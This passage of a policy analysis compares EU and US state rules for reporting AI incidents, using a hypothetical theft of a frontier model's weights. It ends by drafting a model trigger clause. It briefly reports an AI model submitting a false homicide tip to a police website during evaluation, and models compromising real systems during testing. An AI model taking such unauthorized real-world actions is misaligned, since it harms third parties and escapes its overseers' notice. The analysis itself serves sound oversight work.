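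The part of California's act that protects whistleblowers uses a wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but not what the company must report.

### The March theft under each set of rules

The table gives the deadline that would apply if the incident qualified, even where it does not.

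| Rules | Must Larkfield report? | To whom | By when | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, on the better reading | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 15 March; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved and evidence of its role, response, advice to authorities; later, root cause and related patterns |
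| EU AI Act, for a developer that has not signed the Code | Arguable | The same | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| California SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery: 25 March | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours: 13 March | As in California |
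| Illinois | No | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours: 13 March | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description |
| New York RAISE Act, original wording | Probably | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | 72 hours: 13 March | As in Illinois |

If Larkfield sends the EU report on 15 March, its first update is due by 12 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. If Larkfield doesn't yet have some of the information the Code requires, it must state that in the report. An incomplete investigation therefore doesn't justify missing the first deadline.

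### What New York gave up

New York's original act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have covered the theft. It defined a "safety incident" to include "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It did not require anyone to be hurt first. The sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, used a dangerous model stolen by a malicious actor as an example of what companies would have to disclose.

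Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act into line with California's law.

The complaint about specificity is partly fair. A developer could have argued for weeks about whether a theft was "demonstrable evidence" of anything, whereas an injury is easier to recognise. But the legislature could have made the trigger specific by requiring a report whenever model weights leave without permission. Instead it chose injury, which usually comes too late for a warning to help.

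### Four variations

**The thief causes harm later.** On 20 May, attackers use the stolen copy to disable a hospital's systems, and a patient dies. Larkfield learns on 3 June that the attackers used Lark-2. It must report to Illinois and New York by 6 June and to California by 18 June. Illinois officials would first hear of the theft 97 days after it happened, and California officials 109 days after. The AI Office would have known of the theft since March. Larkfield would have to send it a report on the death by 13 June, or by 5 June if the attack also caused serious and irreversible disruption to the hospital. This assumes Larkfield can connect the attack to its model, which it may never be able to do if the attackers run the copy on their own machines.

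**A contractor loses the weights.** A testing company holds a copy of Lark-2, discovers the theft on 10 March and tells Larkfield on 24 March. The Code gives Larkfield five days from when it becomes aware of the theft, so a report on 29 March, four weeks after the theft, would be on time. Contractors often hold facts that a developer needs. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with a testing partner left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. Larkfield's contract should require notice within a day, but a better law would treat the developer as knowing whatever its contractor knows.

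**A customer abuses the API, but no weights leave.** If the customer uses Lark-2 to break into a manufacturer's network and the breach is serious, the Code requires a report within five days. The states require a report only if the harm meets their definition of catastrophic. Copying a model through its answers probably isn't reportable under any of these laws. Access like the Discord group's to Anthropic's Mythos Preview probably isn't reportable under the state laws either, because the group never touched the weights and nobody was hurt. New York's original act listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a separate kind of incident.

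**Larkfield only suspects a theft.** An intruder reached the storage, but the logs for that night are missing. The Code's definition is fairly simple to apply, because unauthorised access to the weights is enough. The state laws again require no report, because there was no injury. If there had been one, Illinois's 72 hours would run from when Larkfield learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. California's 15 days would run from "discovering" the incident, which a developer could take to mean the end of its investigation.

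New York's wording is between the two. New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from either a "determination" that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. It does not specify which applies when the two dates differ. Illinois left out the determination option, which developers would prefer because they control when they make a determination.

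### Why the trigger matters more than the deadline

Comparisons of these laws often focus on reporting deadlines. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026), for example, notes that the 72-hour window in Illinois and New York is considerably shorter than California's 15 days. The difference is irrelevant to the March theft, because even a one-hour deadline in Illinois would not produce a report.

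All these laws also limit only the time between noticing a theft and reporting it, not the time a developer takes to notice. Suppose one developer spends heavily on monitoring, notices a theft after a day and has to report it by the fourth day. A competitor with poor monitoring notices after 80 days and reports on the 83rd. Both have complied with a 72-hour rule, but the careful developer has had to deal with officials, lawyers and perhaps worried customers 79 days earlier. A company that never notices a theft avoids dealing with them altogether.

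An incident involving Anthropic shows how much of the delay can come before the reporting deadline starts to run. On 18 July 2026, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

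*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months. If so, even an immediate call to the police upon discovery would have come more than two months late. No weights leaked, and the state laws would not have required a report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But a company that can go that long without noticing a form its own model submitted could also fail to notice a careful theft of its weights.

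OpenAI's delay in 2023 was different because the company knew about the breach and decided not to tell the authorities. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its models. Executives told staff and the board that April. They did not inform the FBI or the public, reportedly because no customer data was stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

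That belief may have been right, but OpenAI was judging a national security question with less information than the FBI had. Today's laws would probably not have changed the outcome. The hacker took no weights, so the state definitions would not apply, and an employee forum is hard to describe as "secure storage" of a model's associated assets under the EU Code. A developer's most valuable training methods could leak in the same way without anyone being required to tell a government.

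Developers disclose some incidents voluntarily. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Such a process can start the legal reporting period sooner, because it gets facts more quickly to people who can recognise a reportable incident. None of the three state laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so a company where warnings don't get past junior staff may be able to argue that the period started later.

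### General cybersecurity rules that may apply

Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a developer whose shares trade in the United States must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. It may not delay that decision unreasonably. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, even if it causes no injury. If Larkfield were listed and decided on Friday 12 March that the theft was material, it would have to file by Thursday 18 March.

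The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder the response. The US attorney general can delay the filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Because the rule exists for investors, it protects everyone else unevenly. Losing one model could be material to a company that sells little else but immaterial to a large company with many other businesses, even though the stolen model is equally dangerous in both cases. Banking groups asked the commission in May 2025 to drop the requirement, so a compliance officer should confirm the current text.

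The federal law that best fits the March theft is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It provides for covered companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would cover most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, and would count a substantial loss of confidentiality as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, Larkfield would probably have to report the theft.

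However, the duty does not begin until a final rule takes effect. Congress required the rule by October 2025, but CISA later moved its target to May 2026. A developer should check the Federal Register for the rule and its start date before adding the 72-hour limit to its list of reporting deadlines.

In Europe, data protection law may also apply. A company has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The obvious case is the theft of customers' conversations along with the weights. Theft of the weights alone could also count as a breach of personal data, since the European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

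### Who can read a report

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but officials can still share them within government. California and Illinois may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may send one to any other government body and "may consider" the same risks. New York's law states more clearly than the others that the exemption still applies when another body receives the report. A state's exemption cannot bind a federal agency, but federal law has its own exemption for confidential business information.

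California and Illinois require officials to give access to reports about the internal use of models only to people with a specific need to know. Neither state has an equally explicit limit for reports on the theft of a model already on sale, though those reports could be at least as sensitive.

The EU protects reports through the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Unlike the state laws, the Code also states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which should make lawyers less reluctant to send one.

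California must publish anonymised incident totals every year from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. With so few developers and such a narrow definition, California's first report may include no incidents, and a single incident would be hard to keep anonymous.

None of the state laws requires officials to warn anyone. If Larkfield did report a theft, the Illinois agency would have to review the report but would not have to tell the hospitals or the federal government. Early reporting helps only if somebody acts on the information, so a law should also give officials a deadline to act.

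### Costs of early reporting

A lower reporting threshold produces false alarms. If ten developers each had twelve suspected thefts a year, officials would receive 120 reports, or about one every three days. A small office can read that many, and most would end with a short correction. The greater danger is that developers would report every odd login to protect themselves, as banks over-report suspicious payments. Requiring reasonable grounds to believe a theft occurred should prevent most such reports.

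Reporting also takes time from people trying to stop a theft. Larkfield could owe reports to several authorities in the same week, each on a different form. The laws already allow some consolidation. If New York accepts a federal reporting rule as equivalent, a developer can follow that rule and send the state a copy at the same time.

Police who need time to watch a suspect have good reason to delay a public disclosure, such as a securities filing, because the thief could read it. They have much less reason to delay a confidential report to the authorities, which would alert the thief only if it leaked. The thief is more likely to notice when the developer closes the accounts used in the theft.

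The risk to government databases is more serious. In January 2024, attackers broke into CISA's systems, including the one where chemical plants had filed their security plans. CISA found no evidence that the attackers took the plants' data but warned thousands of people that it might have been stolen. An early report on a stolen model would be especially sensitive, because it may describe a security flaw the developer hasn't fixed.

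For this reason, the short, plain description that the American laws require is better for a first report than the EU's longer list. Officials need to know on the first day which model was stolen and whom it could hurt. They can learn later, on the developer's premises, how the thief got in. When Anthropic publicly described how its models had acted on real websites, it similarly left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

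### A better trigger clause

A legislature could replace the injury condition with something like this:

1. A frontier developer shall notify the agency when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a person or an AI model has, without permission, accessed, copied or altered the non-public weights of a frontier model, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
2. The same duty applies to unauthorised use of an unreleased or restricted frontier model, and to the loss of training methods or safeguard details that could materially help someone build or misuse such a model.
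3. The developer shall give notice within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it cannot rule out that a complete copy of the weights has left. Time runs from when the developer, or a contractor that holds the model, knew the relevant facts or would have known them with reasonable diligence.
4. The first notice shall state what may be missing, when the loss began, whether the developer has closed the route, who may be in danger and whom to call. The developer may answer "unknown" and need not describe the method.
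5. The developer shall correct the notice every week until it has established what left. Within 60 days of the first notice, it shall explain how long detection took and why.
6. The agency shall decide within 24 hours whom to warn, and shall record everyone who reads the notice. Nobody may treat the notice as an admission of fault.
7. If an employee accesses weights by accident and copies nothing, the developer need only record the event.

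The first paragraph makes the March theft reportable while a warning could still protect the hospital. The second would cover the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview and probably OpenAI's 2023 intrusion. The second paragraph is also the vaguest part of the clause, because people could disagree about what "materially help" means. The agency would have to publish examples of what qualifies, such as the design of an unreleased model or the rules that trigger a weapons filter.

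The diligence test in the third paragraph addresses slow detection, and American health care already has a test of this kind. Federal privacy rules treat a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known about it with reasonable diligence. If ordinary monitoring would have revealed Larkfield's theft on 2 March, the notice was due on 3 March, and Larkfield was already a week late when it learned of the theft.

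The test could backfire, because a developer that discovers an old theft might hide it rather than admit that its report is already late. The regulator should therefore treat a company that reports within a day of actually finding out far more leniently than one that stays silent. The explanation of how long detection took would also help the regulator decide where to send inspectors, for example to a developer that took 80 days when others took two.

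Illinois could do much of this by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from its definition, but developers would then have to report trivial access by staff too. The regular reviews in New York and Illinois can recommend such a change. California's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so its legislature would have to revisit the definition of an incident on its own initiative.
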